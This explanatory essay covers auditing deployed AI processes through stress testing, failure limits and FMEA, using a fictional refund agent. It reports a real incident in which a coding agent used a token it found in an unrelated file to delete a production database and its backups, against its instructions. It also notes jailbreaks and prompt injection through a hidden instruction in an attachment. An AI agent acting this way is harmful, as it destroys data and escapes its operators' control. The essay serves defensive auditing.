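# Auditing deployed AI-powered processes through stress testing and reliability engineering

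## What an audit of a running AI process examines

An AI-powered process is a complete piece of work, such as paying refunds or sorting insurance claims, that AI models do together with software tools, data, rules and people. Auditors check the process while it is in use, against criteria written beforehand, and judge whether it is fit for that use. Much of their evidence comes from stress tests, which put the process under harsher conditions than normal to find out where and how it fails. Engineers developed most of these methods for aircraft, bridges and large online services. But an AI model can give two different answers to the same input, so each method needs to be re-examined before auditors rely on it for AI-powered processes.

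### The refund process

In this fictional but ordinary example, an online retailer receives 2,000 refund requests a day. An agent (an AI model that takes actions through software tools over several steps) handles each request in five steps: it reads the request, looks up the order, decides whether to refund, pays any refund, and writes to the customer. About 40 requests a day exceed $500 and wait for human reviewers, who can clear 60 a day.

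The retailer may have picked its model for a high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Even if that score carries over fully to the decision step, it doesn't cover the other four steps or anything around them. The look-up tool may return an out-of-date order. The payment tool may have permission to send any sum, in which case the $500 limit exists only in the agent's instructions. A tired reviewer may approve every request. The model's supplier may swap in a new version, and then the score will be for a model the retailer no longer runs.

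Small rates of error also add up along the way. If each step goes right 99 times in 100, and mistakes at one step have nothing to do with mistakes at another, all five go right in 0.99⁵ of cases, or about 95.1 percent. That leaves some 98 requests a day with something wrong in them. (Real mistakes tend to cluster, since one bad order record can spoil the decision, the payment and the letter together.)

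*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that models sit inside pipelines of data, infrastructure and later decisions, so a benchmark gives a narrow view of how the whole pipeline will behave. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) sorts the places where AI systems fail into eleven layers, of which the model is one. The layers run from hardware and power supply up through data, applications and monitoring to an agent's own planning. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, points out that tests before release happen mostly in controlled settings, which cannot account for the dynamics of real use.

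Most evaluators still focus on the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3 percent the full system. Their own review covers 58 documents on audits that do examine the connections between parts, but they found lapses even there. One team set out to audit systems for classifying skin cancer but measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity, the share of real cancers that a model detects. Davis and colleagues also describe a case involving a risk that no benchmark of the model could have revealed. Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts and left the company with only an online form for recourse.

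### One mistaken refund

A customer buys three items for $240 and sends back one that cost $80. A week earlier, the retailer's database team changed the order system, and the field that used to hold each item's price now holds the order total. The agent looks up the order, finds $240, and refunds that amount instead of $80.

The changed field is the fault, the defect or disturbance that starts the problem. The $240 in the agent's working record is the error, a wrong internal state. The failure occurs when the $240 is posted to the customer's account, because that is when wrong service first reaches someone outside the system.

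These definitions follow *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). Under them, a fault can lie dormant. The changed field did no harm for a week, while customers happened to return whole orders. Many errors also never become failures. If the payment tool had compared the amount with the price of the returned item, it would have refused the $240 and the customer would have noticed nothing. An auditor who counts only wrong payments therefore misses any build-up of errors that a check has so far caught.

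The fault behind an AI model's error can be hard to identify. A model may misread one order record in a thousand, with no changed field or bad line of code to explain it. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and in such a case an auditor can hardly offer more than a hypothesis. They also recognize failures in which the process follows its specification but the specification is inadequate. For example, if the refund rules don't cover gifts, the agent may follow every rule and still send the money to the wrong person.

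### Reliable is not the same as safe

Reliability is the probability that a process does the required work under stated conditions for a stated time or number of cases. The retailer might require at most one wrong payment per 1,000 requests, which allows two a day. The definition is awkward to apply to AI agents in general because it assumes a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents have none of these yet. Refund work is narrow enough that an auditor can define all three, at least roughly.

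Safety concerns harm, which a count of failures does not measure. Suppose the refund process sends its letter a day late for one request in twenty. That is 100 failures a day, each of which at worst irritates a customer. Suppose another version makes no mistakes for eleven months, then sends 2,000 customers' bank details to strangers in one night. The second version is far more reliable by a count of failures over the year, but nobody would choose it, because its failures do much more harm.

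Nancy Leveson, who teaches aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has pressed this distinction between reliability and safety for decades. Leveson's column in *Communications of the ACM* gives the example of a chemical plant that can produce chemicals very reliably while polluting its surroundings. Harm can also occur when every component works as specified. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) uses the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost. Each component met its specification, but the problem arose from the interaction between the sensors in the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines. The refund process could fail in the same way. Suppose the courier's system marks a parcel as returned once someone scans the label, and the agent pays once a parcel is marked as returned. Both would be working as specified,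 but a thief could post empty boxes and collect refunds, and reliability figures for the two parts would not reveal the problem.

Safety and reliability can conflict. If the retailer halts all payments whenever something looks odd, the process becomes safer, but customers get their refunds less reliably.

Leveson goes further and argues that numerical estimates of safety have nothing to do with reality, because virtually every accident in the hundreds of reports Leveson examined had been ruled out by a risk assessment. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because accident reports leave out the systems that had a risk assessment and no accident. Still, the warning fits rare disasters well, since there are few cases to count. Failure rates are useful for ordinary wrong payments, where 2,000 requests a day provide enough data to estimate them.

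### What an audit adds to testing

Suppose the agent pays the wrong sum in 30 of 1,000 trial requests. If only one wrong payment per 1,000 is allowed, that is 30 times the limit. Without a limit, an auditor can't judge whether the agent passed. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines a software audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, standards, plans and the like. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) starts from this definition. So an auditor needs stated criteria, evidence and some independence from the people who built the process, and must reach a verdict.

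The dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, shows what happens without agreed criteria. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because its false alarm rates differed by race. The developer replied that its scores met another standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues report an analysis that confirmed both claims, each under its own definition of fairness, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

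Evidence must also match the criterion. According to Davis and colleagues, aerospace auditors are external and independent, follow a traceable process under a recognised standard, and test at the level of the requirement, so a requirement on the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. Auditors checking a limit on wrong payments therefore need to run tests through to the payment, since grading the model's answers would test only part of the system.

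Few AI audits look like this so far. In the review by Davis and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of the documents propose an approach instead of applying an existing one, fewer than half use the word "auditor", and about a third describe audits that end in a pass, a fail or a similar clear-cut result. The searches ended in November 2024, so the figures exclude the two years of work since then, including most writing on agents.

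*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses when an assumption no longer holds. For the refund process, these assumptions would include the model version, the payment tool's permissions and the daily number of requests.

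### Internal, commissioned and regulatory audits

Employees of the retailer, preferably from outside the refund team, carry out an internal audit. They can read the agent's instructions, the logs and the payment records, and they can keep coming back. But they work for the organisation they are judging, and Raji and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to stay objective.

In a commissioned audit, the retailer pays an outside firm, which has less reason to be lenient than the retailer's own staff but still has some if it wants next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues, who write about the developers of the most capable models and distrust companies "checking their own homework", want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also call for work on payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent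 on the companies they audit. The same conflict of interest exists when a firm audits a retailer's refund desk, though that audit hardly needs all of these safeguards.

In a regulatory audit, a public authority applies criteria set by law and can compel answers. The law may include little detail about method. For example, the European Union's AI Act calls for audits of quality management, but according to Davis and colleagues it offers little guidance on where in a system the audits should take place, who should take part or what to evaluate.

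Auditors' access varies with their independence. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams usually see everything, outside firms see part, and regulators see part or all. Independent researchers and ordinary users see only the inputs and outputs. Even internal auditors may be unable to inspect the model if a supplier owns it. Davis and colleagues discuss an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where dependence on vendors for data and models limited what the company and its auditors could check.

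Evidence about the system surrounding a model cannot replace evidence about the model itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. An audit of the surrounding system can establish whether staff would detect a jailbreak and limit the damage, but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

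### Where the approach came from

Explosions of missiles in their own silos did much to start system safety engineering. On the American Atlas and Titan programmes of the 1950s, each engineer was responsible for the safety of one component, and nobody was responsible for the interfaces between components. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up during operational testing within eighteen months of the fleet entering service. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes one of the accidents. The designers of a silo elevator had chosen its counterweights for raising a fuelled missile and had not considered that a crew might need to lower one. The first time a crew tried, the mechanism failed in the last five feet. The US Air Force issued its first system safety specification in 1962, and a standard for the whole Department of Defense followed in 1969.

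Commercial aviation engineers instead trace each hazard to components, give every component a reliability target, and change the design after each accident. Leveson credits much of this approach's success to designs that change slowly, so that old lessons stay valid. An AI-powered process lacks that advantage when its model changes several times a year. Disasters can also happen under a mature system of audits. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators traced them in part to a change in control software that had gone into service without adequate review.

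Structural engineers contributed the safety margin and the proof load test, in which they put more weight on a bridge than it should ever have to carry and measure how far it bends. Site reliability engineering, which began at Google in 2003, applied similar thinking to online services. Its practitioners set a measurable target for a service, count failures against it, and hold back new releases once failures reach the limit the target allows.

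In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, adapted audit practices from other industries to AI. They borrowed three practices from aerospace: checklists, tracing requirements through a design, and failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways a part can fail and the effects of each failure. They also borrowed the medical device industry's design history file, a running record of how a product was developed, and finance's model of an internal auditor with free access to people and records.

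Their framework has five stages. In Scoping, the auditors settle what the system is for, which principles apply and whom it might harm. In Mapping, they identify the people and parts involved and begin analyzing failures. In Artifact Collection, they gather the documents, including descriptions of the data and of the model's known limits. In Testing, they try to make the system fail, starting with the risks they ranked highest. In Reflection, they compare the results with the original expectations and write a repair plan and a report.

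The framework needs some adjustment to suit the refund process. It was designed mainly for use before launch, and its criteria are ethical principles, which ordinary reliability work does not usually cover, according to the paper. The paper illustrates the framework with two invented projects, a photo booth that detects smiles and a screening tool for child abuse. These examples make the steps clear but are not evidence that the framework catches failures other methods miss.

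An auditor of the running refund process would begin by mapping it and setting limits on acceptable failure, then work out how it can fail and how many test runs are needed for a sound answer. The auditor then repeats and rewords the same requests, deliberately breaks the order look-up, sends more work than the reviewers can clear, attacks the process as a fraudster would, and plants known mistakes to see whether reviewers, second models and alarms catch them. After these tests, the auditor samples live traffic and tests again whenever the model or a tool changes. Finally, the auditor gives a verdict that others can check and states what the tests could not establish.

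## Mapping the process and setting limits for failure

Auditors need to map the refund process as it runs now, because the retailer's own documents may describe how it ran a year ago or how it was planned. They can start by tracing twenty or so recent refunds from the customer's message to the bank entry, using logs, payment records and suppliers' bills, and noting every person and system involved in each one. The sample should include a few refunds that went to a reviewer and a few that went wrong. Tracing refunds this way can reveal parts of the process that no document mentions, such as a script that a former employee wrote to resend failed payments.

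For each step, the auditors record the model and its version, the prompt (the written instructions the model receives), the data sources, the tools, the credentials, the people who take over and the outside suppliers. A credential is anything that gives access, such as a password or an access token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. For the refund process, the map might look like this:

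| Step | Model and prompt | Data and tools | Credential, and what it could do | People and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Supplier's newest version; support team's prompt | Customer's message and attachments | Key to the model service: run up unlimited charges | Model supplier |
| Look up the order | Same | Order database | Database login: change or delete any order | Database team |
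| Decide | Same | Order record, refund rules | None | Reviewers, above $500 |
| Pay | Same | Payment tool | Payment token: send any sum to any account | Payment company |
| Write to the customer | Same | Customer records, e-mail | Mail login: send any customer's data to any address | E-mail company |

Some of these entries would worry an auditor before any testing. The retailer always uses the supplier's newest model, so the version can change overnight. The handoff to reviewers also needs a closer look, because if reviewers see only the agent's summary and not the order, they can't tell when the agent has mistaken an order total for the price of one item.

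### What each credential could do

The fourth column is a short permission inventory. People tend to describe a credential by its purpose, so the support team would probably say the payment token is "for refunds". The auditor should write down everything the token could do if the agent misused it. Here it could send $50,000 to a stranger, because the $500 limit exists only in the agent's prompt. Suppliers' documentation covers most of these permissions, and the auditor can check the rest on a test account.

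The inventory also has to cover credentials that nobody gave the agent. If the agent can read files on a computer, it can use any working password or token in those files. An auditor therefore has to search everything the agent can reach, which takes much longer than copying the list of tools.

The PocketOS incident shows why. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the one its customers were using. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume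 at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the volume had the same name in staging and in production.

PocketOS had created the Railway token to add and remove web domains. A map of the process would have shown that the token was stored in a file the agent could read, and that it could also be used to delete the production database and its backups, with no way to undo the deletion. Anyone who read that entry would have had reason to move or replace the token.

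Crane says that Railway's page for creating tokens gave no warning of their power, but an audit could have produced the line from Railway's documentation, where the facts were scattered over several pages. Another customer had lost a volume in the same way on 13 April, eleven days earlier. In the support thread, Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee quoted documentation that described such deletions as permanent. The employee also explained that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the website's dashboard. Crane quotes another page, on which Railway stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. An auditor who asked what each credential could delete, and whether the data could be recovered, would have had reason to read both pages.

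Crane, the founder of PocketOS, says the company could not have restricted the token by operation, environment or resource. Replying for Railway, the supplier, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this token had the widest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that the page didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be largely right. The narrower tokens restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions permissions for particular actions only for a separate login method meant for outside apps. So a token for changing production domains, even one limited to a single project, might still have been able to delete that project's database. An inventory should record both which actions a credential allows and where it allows them.

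Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Railway later recovered the data, and it now delays every deletion by 48 hours, whichever way the command arrives. (Only a trial restore can show whether a backup works, so that belongs with the fault tests.)

The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. That text is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked for an explanation will usually produce a plausible one, whether or not it is true. The deletion does show that a written rule did not stop the agent from using a working token. The refund process has the same weakness, which can be fixed by enforcing the $500 limit in the payment tool, where the agent can't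 ignore it.

### How aviation ties probability to harm

From the map, the auditors know roughly what the process could do wrong. They then need to know how often the retailer can tolerate each kind of failure, which depends on the harm it causes.

Aircraft engineers use severity classes to set limits for failure. *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives the highest probability allowed for each class. Each figure is an average probability per flight hour for one failure condition, such as the loss of a particular function.

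| Class | Typical consequence | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

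The figure of one in a billion comes from rough estimates made in the 1960s, when British officials were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.

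The method is useful even though the inputs were rough. If the refund process is allowed one wrong payment per 1,000 requests, and the auditors find ten separate ways for a payment to go wrong, they can allow each one a rate of one in 10,000. Without that division, ten teams could each meet a limit of one in 1,000 while the whole process made ten wrong payments per 1,000 requests.

Calculating that a failure meets the one-in-a-billion limit doesn't satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or that do harm only in extremely rare conditions. This single-failure rule suits AI processes well because an auditor can check it against the map without estimating how often a model errs. PocketOS would have failed the check, since one mistaken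 command destroyed both the data and its backups.

### Integrity levels, per hour and per demand

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from machinery and industrial plant. It sets targets for each safety function, which is a specific protective action. The IEC's overview of the standard (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers compare the risk without the function to the risk society will tolerate, and the gap determines how reliable the function must be. Suppose that without the function, an accident would kill someone about once every 10 years. Reducing that to about once every 800 years means cutting the risk by a factor of 80, so the function may fail in no more than one of every 80 emergencies.

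The standard sorts these requirements into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, reproduces the table:

| Level | Low-demand mode: probability of failure per demand | High-demand or continuous mode: probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |
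| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |

Low-demand mode covers functions that are needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. Functions needed more often belong in the right-hand column.

Mixing up the columns can produce absurd claims. Suppose the retailer's check for misaddressed letters lets one through to the wrong customer per million requests. By the per-demand column, that looks better than SIL 4. But the process handles 2,000 requests a day, or about 83 an hour, so the check fails about 83 times per million hours. That is about eight times the limit for SIL 1, the lowest level, which allows 10 per million hours. The levels concern physical danger, and nobody would assign one to a refund letter,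 but the same mistake is easy to make with any limit. For the refund process, "per request" is the clearest unit, and every limit should state it.

The standard also governs how engineers specify and build a function, because a test of finished parts can miss a mistake in the specification. IEC's overview cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, 44 percent of which were caused primarily by poor specification. The rules on how a function is built are hard to apply to an AI model. The retailer can't show how its supplier built the model, so it could hardly vouch for a safety function that the model performs. It could much more easily defend a few lines of ordinary code in the payment tool that compare the refund with the price of the returned item.

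### Limits for the refund process

The retailer can borrow the idea of severity classes without borrowing the aviation figures. Its version might have four classes:

| Class | Example | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A letter goes out a day late | 1 per 100 requests | Repair in the normal course of work |
| Major | A wrong payment | 1 per 1,000 requests | Freeze changes once the month's allowance is gone |
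| Severe | One customer's data goes to another | 1 per 1,000,000 requests | Stop the letters and investigate the first case |
| Catastrophic | Thousands of customers' bank details leak | No single fault may cause it | Redesign before continuing |

For the major class, the retailer can borrow the service-level objective, a measurable target used in site reliability engineering. The objective here is for at least 99.9 percent of requests to end without a wrong payment. The error budget is the remaining 0.1 percent, which is two wrong payments a day, or 60 in 30 days.

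With an error budget, a team decides in advance when to stop making changes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a policy for an invented game service at Google. If the service has exceeded its budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its objective. If a single incident uses more than 20 percent of the budget, the team must investigate the cause and commit to a top-priority repair. The policy restricts releases because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70 percent of outages.

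Suppose the refund agent normally makes one wrong payment a day, which uses 30 of the 60 in the budget. Google Cloud's worked scenarios also assume that ordinary background errors use half the budget. Then the database team changes the price field, and the agent makes 15 extra wrong payments a day for three days before anyone repairs it. The first day's 15 already exceed 20 percent of the budget, which is 12, so the retailer must investigate. By the third day the 30-day total is 75, which is over the budget. Under a rule like Thurgood's, the retailer would repair the field at once but postpone switching to a new prompt and a cheaper model. Because the count covers a rolling 30 days, the freeze would last four weeks, until the first bad day dropped out of the total.

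Two things make this harder with an AI model. First, a freeze covers only the changes that the retailer controls. The supplier could still replace the model during the freeze, so the retailer should lock the model version in advance if the supplier allows it. Second, a freeze doesn't prevent wrong payments caused by the model itself rather than by a recent change. The retailer could send more requests to human reviewers, but they can handle only 20 more a day, about 1 percent of the 1,960 that the agent now settles alone. If that isn't enough, the remaining option is to slow or stop payments.

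### Why severe failures need their own limit

Suppose that in one month the agent makes 20 wrong payments and sends 10 customers' data to strangers. Those 30 failures are well within a combined budget of 60, but the data leaks alone occur once in every 6,000 requests, about 167 times their limit. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes the same complaint about standard accuracy scores, which can't distinguish a mostly safe agent from one whose rare failures do irreversible harm. Weighting the failures, say by counting a leak as 50 wrong payments, only makes the problem harder to see, because fewer wrong payments would still leave room in the budget for more leaks.

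A limit of one in a million allows the refund process to leak one customer's data about every 500 days, but the retailer should not treat any leak as acceptable. If the process were just meeting the limit, the chance of seeing any leak in a given 30 days would be about 6 percent. A single leak is therefore a reason to suspect that the true rate is higher, and it would be reckless to wait for a second before acting. The retailer can't show by ordinary testing that it meets such a limit, because this would take an enormous number of test runs. Auditors have to rely more on the design, for example by checking whether the letter-writing step can open the records of any customer other than the one it is answering.

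### Who should set the limits

The IEC defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, so test results cannot determine how much risk is tolerable. In aviation, the regulator sets failure limits that the manufacturer must meet, but no authority publishes a permitted rate of wrong refunds, so the retailer must choose one.

The manager responsible for refunds can reasonably propose the limit on overpayments, since the retailer bears the loss. If a typical overpayment is $160, as in the earlier example, two a day cost about $117,000 a year, which the manager can compare with the price of better checks. But underpayments cost the customer, and a single limit on "wrong payments" would let the retailer accept more of them in exchange for fewer overpayments. Counting the two separately would prevent this. The harm from leaked data falls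 almost entirely on customers, so someone responsible for their interests, such as a data protection officer, should set that limit within the law.

The team that built the agent shouldn't set its pass mark, and neither should the auditor, who would then be judging the process against a personal opinion. Someone still has to approve the mark, but James Cook of IBM warns in Aquino's article that when one agent does work that several departments used to share, it can be unclear whether human resources, IT, compliance or the process owner is responsible for it. Thurgood's policy names an author, reviewers and an approver, gives a date for its next review, and refers disputes about the budget to the chief technology officer. A retailer could copy these provisions almost unchanged, provided it does so before the test results arrive.

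### Tightening the limits as human review goes

For refunds above $500, what customers and the retailer experience depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the reviewers miss it. If the two are independent:

rate of wrong payments = agent's error rate × reviewers' miss rate

Britain's safety regulator, HSE, offers a starting figure for the second term, the reviewers' miss rate. It assumes that an operator in a well-designed industrial plant fails to take the correct action about once in every 10 times it is needed, or once in 100 at best. If the reviewers miss one error in 10, the agent could be wrong on one large refund in 100 and the process would still meet its limit of one in 1,000. Without the reviewers, the agent's own error limit would have to be one in 1,000, which is ten times tighter. The limit would tighten a hundredfold if the reviewers had missed only one error in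 100, HSE's best case. If the retailer removed the reviewers and left the agent as it was, wrong payments among the 40 large refunds a day would rise from about one a month to 12.

HSE's figures describe people responding to alarms in industrial plants, and reviewers of an AI model's work may do worse. Aquino cites research in which people tended to accept AI output with little scrutiny, and a study in which managers were less likely to review documents carefully when they believed an "AI employee" had written them. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify crew error. It lets a manufacturer rely on crew action only after verifying that the aircraft gives a warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can be expected to take the right action in time. A retailer could apply the same three conditions to its reviewers before counting their review as a safeguard in the calculation,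 and then plant mistakes to measure how often they miss them.

A retailer that removes its reviewers may also need a tighter limit on the outcome itself. A reviewer who sees the same odd refund three times in a morning can call the database team, whereas an agent working alone may repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone looks. The Princeton University researchers argue that the required reliability rises with autonomy, and that ways to undo an action matter most where nobody checks it first. They expect unsupervised agents in critical infrastructure to need between 99.9 and 99.999 percent reliability. Mistaken refunds are much less dangerous than power grid failures, but many are just as hard to reverse, so the retailer could hold large payments for a day before releasing them.

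## Working out how the process can fail

Once the retailer has set its limits, the auditors look for ways the refund process could break them. They can use three established engineering methods. With failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each step and work out what would happen if it went wrong. With a fault tree, they start from one unwanted event and work back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. With system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the instructions that people and programs give one another and look for circumstances in which an instruction would do harm. Each method reveals problems in the refund process that the other two would probably miss.

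### A table of failure modes

FMEA began in a US military standard in the late 1940s, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). A team lists the ways each step of the process could fail and records a cause and an effect for each failure. For refunds, the team should include someone from support, someone from the database team and at least one reviewer, because none of them knows the whole process.

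The team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Severity measures the harm. In Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a failure that the customer probably won't notice scores 1, and one that leaves the customer uncomfortable or annoyed scores 4 to 6. Car makers keep the top scores for danger to people, but organisations can write their own scales, so the retailer might keep 10 for a leak of thousands of customers' bank details. The detection score is higher the more easily a failure gets past the existing checks.

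Occurrence measures how often a failure happens. Teaching material from the University of Idaho includes a scale on which 2 means one in 100,000, 4 means one in 2,500 and 6 means one in 100. Suppose someone changes a database field every two months, as in the earlier example, and each change causes 45 wrong payments. The process handles about 120,000 requests in two months, so the rate is about one in 2,700, which scores 4. The same material includes a second scale, on which 4 means one in 16,667, so auditors have to name the scale they use.

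With illustrative scores, part of the table might look like this:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds the order total for one item | Changed database field | Overpayment | 5 | 4 | 8 | 160 | Make the payment tool compare the refund with the item's price |
| Agent refunds the wrong person for a gift | Rules don't cover gifts | The right person goes unpaid | 6 | 3 | 7 | 126 | Write a rule for gifts |
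| Letter goes out a day late | Queue at the e-mail company | Slight annoyance | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Add an alarm for long queues |
| Agent pays twice | Payment tool times out after paying | Overpayment | 5 | 3 | 6 | 90 | Make the tool refuse a repeated request number |
| Agent miscounts the returned items | Vague message from the customer | Wrong payment | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 | Ask the customer to confirm the items |
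| Agent e-mails out the customer file | Hidden instruction in an attachment | Thousands of bank details leak | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 | Limit the mail login to one customer's data |

FMEA is good at finding problems like the double payment. Few people would think of this one while discussing the whole process, but someone who asks how the payment step alone could fail will soon ask what happens when a confirmation goes missing.

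Barsalou notes that an FMEA is less useful once a process is running, because the team can no longer prevent the early problems. But an auditor of a running process has logs, and can use them to replace many of the guesses in the occurrence column with counts.

### The trouble with multiplying the scores

The product in the table is the risk priority number, which can run from 1 to 1,000. Teams traditionally start with the highest number and work down until time or money runs out. The leak of bank details scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 and the miscounted items score 5 × 4 × 3 = 60, although the leak is far worse. The late letter scores 120. A team that ran out of time halfway down would have fixed the mail queue but not the leak.

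One reason is that the formula gives all three scores equal weight. Another is that multiplying the scores isn't meaningful. Raising the occurrence score from 2 to 4 doubles the product, but on the scale used here the failure becomes 40 times as frequent. Severity has no unit, so a score of 10 can't be said to be twice as bad as a 5.

In 2019 the American car industry body AIAG and its German counterpart VDA replaced the risk priority number in the industry's main handbook with a rating called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). The team looks up its three scores in a table, which gives a rating of High, Medium or Low. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. For a High rating, the team must act or write down a strong reason why the current measures are enough. A Medium rating calls for an action or a reason, and a Low rating requires neither.

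Barsalou compares a failure that scores 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection with one that scores 2, 6 and 10. Both have a risk priority number of 120, but the first rates High and the second Low. The retailer's late letter has the same scores as the second failure, so it would drop to Low.

Action Priority can still rate a severe failure Low. In another of Barsalou's examples, a failure with a severity of 8 gets that rating because its occurrence score is 1. That may be reasonable for a steel bracket with decades of records, but for an AI agent, a score of 1 may mean only that nobody has seen the failure yet. According to Quality Digest (2020), teams using the older method were already told to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its scores. The retailer should keep that rule whichever method it uses, because it would put the leak of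 bank details on the list for action however rare the team thinks it is.

The new method may not save much work. When Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores, acting on every failure rated High or Medium required about as many actions as the common rule of acting on any failure whose scores multiply to 100 or more. Acting only on those rated High required fewer. Real teams may not assign scores the way the simulation did, but the result suggests that the method's main benefit is changing which failures get attention first.

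VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) also describes the handbook's seven-step procedure. Its later steps require the team to give each action an owner and a deadline, and to confirm afterwards that the action worked. An auditor who finds an old FMEA at the retailer should check those entries first, because a row about the mail login gives no protection if nobody limited the login.

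### What has gone wrong with other agents

A team filling in the table can list only the failures it thinks of, so it helps to start from failures that researchers have recorded. The best-known list is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, produced in 2025. They studied traces, which are step-by-step records of agents at work, and sorted the failures into 14 modes in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the sample at more than 200 traces from seven frameworks for running groups of agents, and gives the share of failures in each category:

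| Category | Share of failures | What it might look like in refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | The rules don't cover gifts |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | One agent passes on an "amount" that another takes to mean something else |
| Verification | 21.3% | Nobody compares the payment with the item's price |

Three annotators each labelled 15 traces independently to test whether different people would apply the labels in the same way. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but 15 traces is a small sample, and annotators can agree on every label even if the list of labels is incomplete.

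An auditor can use the 14 modes as prompts for the FMEA team but shouldn't copy the percentages into the occurrence column. The percentages are shares of recorded failures, so they don't measure how often a task fails. They also come from groups of agents, while the refund process uses a single agent. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) have since worked with IBM to apply the taxonomy to agents that handle faults in computer systems. Their reason was that a success rate alone doesn't show where a run failed or how to fix it, which is also true of a count of wrong refunds.

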